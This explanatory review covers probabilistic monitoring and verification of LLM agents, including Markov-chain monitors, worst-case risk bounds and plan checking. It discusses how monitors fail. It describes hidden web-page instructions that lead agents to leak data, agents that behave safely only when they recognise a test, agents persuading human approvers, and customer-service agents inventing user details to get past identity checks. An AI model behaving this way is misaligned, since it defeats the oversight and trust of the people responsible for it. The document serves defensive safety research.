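An office agent's environment is harder to model than a drone's. A drone obeys known physics, and its builders can measure how often it drops an object. An office agent deals with websites, colleagues and other programs, and there is no agreed model of how they respond.

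### Turning recorded runs into a Markov chain

The common remedy is to record many runs, sort every moment in them into a small number of abstract states, and count the transitions between those states. This is feasible partly because agents' actions vary far less than their text. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports between 6 and 42 kinds of action in the data it covers. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a chain with five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", built from 2,375 transitions in 285 runs. In that chain, an agent at the "mild" level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, so a monitor that waits for severe risk would react too late in those cases.

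Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a learned chain to predict violations before they happen. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. Three facts give at most eight abstract states.
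2. A program counts transitions in recorded runs. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, in the kitchen", or about 17%. The program can also add one imaginary observation of every possible transition, so that an event doesn't get probability zero just because it never came up.
3. PRISM computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, P=? [ G ¬unsafe ], from each abstract state. The program stores the answers, so looking one up takes less than a twentieth of a second.
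4. If the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a state with a probability of 0.86 triggers a warning that names the rule at risk.

They tested this in a simulated household, on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 runs:

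| Monitor's response | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Adds a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent led to 38 fewer unsafe outcomes and 49 fewer completed tasks per 100 tasks. Warning the agent led to 27 fewer unsafe outcomes and only 12 fewer completed tasks. Warnings seem preferable if the harm is minor, but about one task in seven still involved unsafe behaviour, and the agent can ignore a warning.

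Wang and Wei measured false alarms on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. In scenarios where nothing went wrong, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but it raised false alarms in 75% of cases at 0.5 and in every case at 0.7. The longest advance warning they report, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7, where an alarm can't distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At 0.3 the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, and in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

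The predicted probabilities in these tests have no guarantee of accuracy. The theory that Wang and Wei rely on requires 185 to 1,016 runs for driving, and 530 to about 100,000 for the household agent, to get within 10 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. They used 30 runs to see whether the warnings would be useful with realistic amounts of data.

### Learning while the agent works

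ProbGuard's Markov chain stays fixed once the agent is in use. Koohestani's system, AgentGuard, learns an MDP instead and keeps updating it during operation. The MDP's actions are the agent's tool calls, and its probabilities describe what happens next, such as whether a program passes its tests. Storm periodically rechecks the updated model.

The demonstration uses RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools. AgentGuard can compute the highest probability that RepairAgent fixes the bug and the lowest expected number of steps. If that lowest number is very large, RepairAgent is probably stuck in a loop, and AgentGuard can stop it before it spends more money.

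The highest probability of success computed from an MDP assumes that the agent always picks the best tool, so it can overstate how often the agent succeeds. Suppose one tool fixes a bug 80% of the time and another 20%, and the agent picks the worse tool three times out of four. The highest probability is 80%, but this agent succeeds only 35% of the time.

AgentGuard also estimates its probabilities from observed frequencies without a margin of error, so its early results could be far off. Confidence sequences could provide that margin. Koohestani presents the system as a proof of concept and doesn't measure how accurate its predictions are. Developers still have to define the states by hand.

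### When one state covers two situations

Suppose a learned chain has a state called "has read a web page". After an ordinary page, the agent leaks confidential data at the next step with probability 0.1%. One page in 100 contains hidden instructions to leak the data, and after reading such a page, the agent does so with probability 50%. The chain has a single leak probability for both situations, the weighted average of about 0.6%.

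This is correct as an average over all pages. But the monitor calculates a 99.4% chance of a safe next step even when the agent has just read the hidden instructions, so a threshold of 0.9 wouldn't trigger a warning. The average can also change even if the agent doesn't. If attackers plant their instructions on one page in five, the probability of a leak rises to about 10%.

Recording more runs makes the 0.6% figure more precise but doesn't fix either problem. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their sample-size bounds cover the error from having too few runs, not the error from a poor choice of states.

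*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes testing a chain before anyone relies on it. The method groups similar steps into states automatically, then checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the predictions. If it does, the states leave out relevant information. The method also compares the chain with runs not used to build it. On seven artificial data sets, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed from the observed one by at most 5.3 percentage points. The researchers leave tests on two standard benchmarks of agent behaviour for future work. Looking back only one extra state could also miss the effect of a web page the agent read twenty steps earlier.

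Another approach is to use recorded runs to determine which states to keep separate. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) combines abstraction guided by a language model with automata learning, a family of methods that can separate two states if the runs continue differently from them. In the web-page example, this would help only if the recorded runs included enough malicious pages to show the difference.

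### Two checks that miss the same thing

Engineers often add a second check in case the first one misses something. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of an agent's attempts to send confidential data. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of attempts. But if they use the same language model, they may miss the same kinds of attempts, such as those involving files in a particular language. In the worst case they miss the same attempts every time, and 5% still get through. Testing each detector separately can't distinguish these cases, so engineers have to run both on the same attempts and count how often both miss.

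*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute an upper bound on risk that holds regardless of how such errors depend on each other. In the paper's example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and emails it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 90%, file B with probability 20%, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

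If these events are independent, the email has a 27.2% chance of containing sensitive data. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, which contributes 10%, and B is sensitive only on other occasions, which brings the total to 30%. If the company blocks any email with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence would let this email through.

The monitor pauses each tool call and works out the ways sensitive data could have reached it. Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each added event. A faster version tracks only single events and pairs, so its estimate of the worst case may be too high but never too low.

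On short sequences of shell commands, a simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the cases where the exact worst case was over the limit. The faster version missed none and took about 0.2 seconds on average. These results show that the faster version approximates the worst case well, but not how many real leaks it would stop, because the researchers generated the error rates of the detectors and redaction tools at random.

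The bound can become useless on long runs. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% probability of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. The monitor also needs information about what each command does with data, which is impractical to provide when agents write their own scripts. The bound also holds only if an attacker can't change the failure rates, but someone who knows which wording the redaction tool misses could make it fail every time.

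Dependence matters much less when every part has to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of protection that must all hold. If each holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability 97.03% if they are independent, and at least 97% even if they are not. Adding the failure probabilities therefore gives a safe upper bound on the chance that any layer fails, as it did for the two health services. But multiplying the miss rates of checks that back each other up requires evidence about how often they fail together.

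### Plans written by a language model

A language model can also write a plan in advance for ordinary software to carry out. PRISM can then check the plan like any other policy, without a model of the language model itself. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a language model writes the rule lists, and the system rechecks its library of them before every task.

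In the main test, a simulated robot visits three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle, and 30% of its moves slip sideways. The language model writes general rules, such as allowing a move if it brings the robot closer to its goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path. PRISM checks the rules on a few small maps. If they fail, the language model receives the states where runs most often go wrong and the rules responsible. In one case, the probability of avoiding the obstacle was 0.187 instead of the required 0.7. The language model then changed the responsible rule to exclude moves that could slip into the obstacle's path.

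The researchers then checked the finished lists on maps that had played no part in writing them, many of them larger. The table gives the share of maps on which PRISM verified every requirement:

| How the rules were produced | Random maps | Maps with a repeated layout pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with feedback and repair | 91% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, first attempt | 76% | 43% |
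| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 60% |

No method passed on the two long Pac-Man games. For the shorter of these, the permitted risk was only 0.009 above the lowest risk that any policy could achieve, so passing required a nearly perfect plan. A failed check delays the system but doesn't make it less safe, because the system uses only lists that PRISM has verified. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took more than 13 minutes.

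Each guarantee holds for an MDP that the researchers supplied, including the exact probability of slipping. This approach suits a robot or a scheduler, for which someone can write such a model, but it doesn't help much with an agent that answers a company's email.

### Does the agent behave in tests as it does in use?

Engineers can skip the formal model by running the agent on test tasks and counting violations. The usual sample-size rules then apply to the violation rate.

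Whole runs of an agent can be independent samples if engineers reset its memory before each one, as with the delivery robot, and draw the task at random. Bensalem and colleagues object that standard sampling theory doesn't fit agents, because each step depends on earlier ones and the same instruction can lead to different plans. They are right about steps, but the samples here are whole runs, and independent samples can differ from one another. Their point about updates is stronger, because engineers must restart the count of runs when they replace the language model, as they must after other software updates.

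A confidence interval from tests also applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. A language model might recognise a test from clues such as an invented company or an almost empty file system. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real runs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see violations in about 0.1% of runs. If they see ten in 10,000, the exact 95% interval is 0.05% to 0.18%, which excludes the 1% rate in real use. More tests would only narrow the interval around 0.1%.

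If the testers knew that the agent recognises at most 90% of tests, they could multiply the upper end by ten to get a limit of 1.8%. But that share is hard to measure, since the agent may recognise a test without noting it in its reasoning. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs puts any limit on the rate in use. Tests can also overstate the rate, because an agent that believes its surroundings are fake may run risks that it would otherwise avoid.

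A Markov chain learned from test runs has the same weakness. Learning from real use, as AgentGuard does, avoids it, but some of the data then comes from real failures.

Engineers can also leave the agent's choices open and prove a limit on what the surrounding software permits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one system that treats the language model as a non-deterministic part of a finite model. For example, suppose an agent can send a confidential file only with a person's approval, and that person wrongly approves at most 0.1% of requests. If the software allows ten requests a day, the probability of a wrongly approved file that day is at most 1%. This limit holds even if the agent recognises tests. However, it depends on the 0.1% figure, which an agent could raise by learning to write more persuasive requests.

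### Can anyone specify what the agent must not do?

Bensalem and colleagues argue for formal guarantees because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, so testing alone can't provide enough assurance where safety is critical. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms without disturbing residents during rest periods. Software can check the plan against the rest periods before the robot leaves, but whether a room is closed for a clinical procedure depends on conditions at the time, and a resident may step into the corridor while the robot is moving. They conclude that each stage needs its own check and measured probability.

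The main objection is that somebody has to write the requirements correctly. Dantas and colleagues consider this the bottleneck and cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning tasks into a formal language. 96.1% of its translations were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A verifier that works from a wrong translation can approve an unsafe plan. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. But even a perfect translator can't add a requirement that nobody thought of. The first model of the robot that handed over table legs left out the possibility of dropping one, and a model of an office could leave out many more things.

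Blocking unsafe actions one at a time also isn't enough. In a study of customer-service agents that Dantas and colleagues cite, monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Some agents got around identity checks by inventing user details. Another system steers the language model to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The effect of enforcing a rule on task success therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the agent gets a safe way to continue.

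Probabilistic methods for verifying these agents are rare. Dantas and colleagues found only one, ProbGuard, among their 38 studies, though their original search missed AgentGuard. Existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while software projects can take hundreds of actions. None of the reviewed methods gives a formal guarantee for a whole open-ended task. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, because each claim rests on one or two narrow studies.

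Still, the objection is much stronger against some guarantees than others. Guaranteeing that an agent never harms the company would require a model of the company. Guaranteeing that it never emails a file from a particular folder without approval requires specifying only the folder, the action and the approval step, and engineers can enforce that rule in ordinary software.
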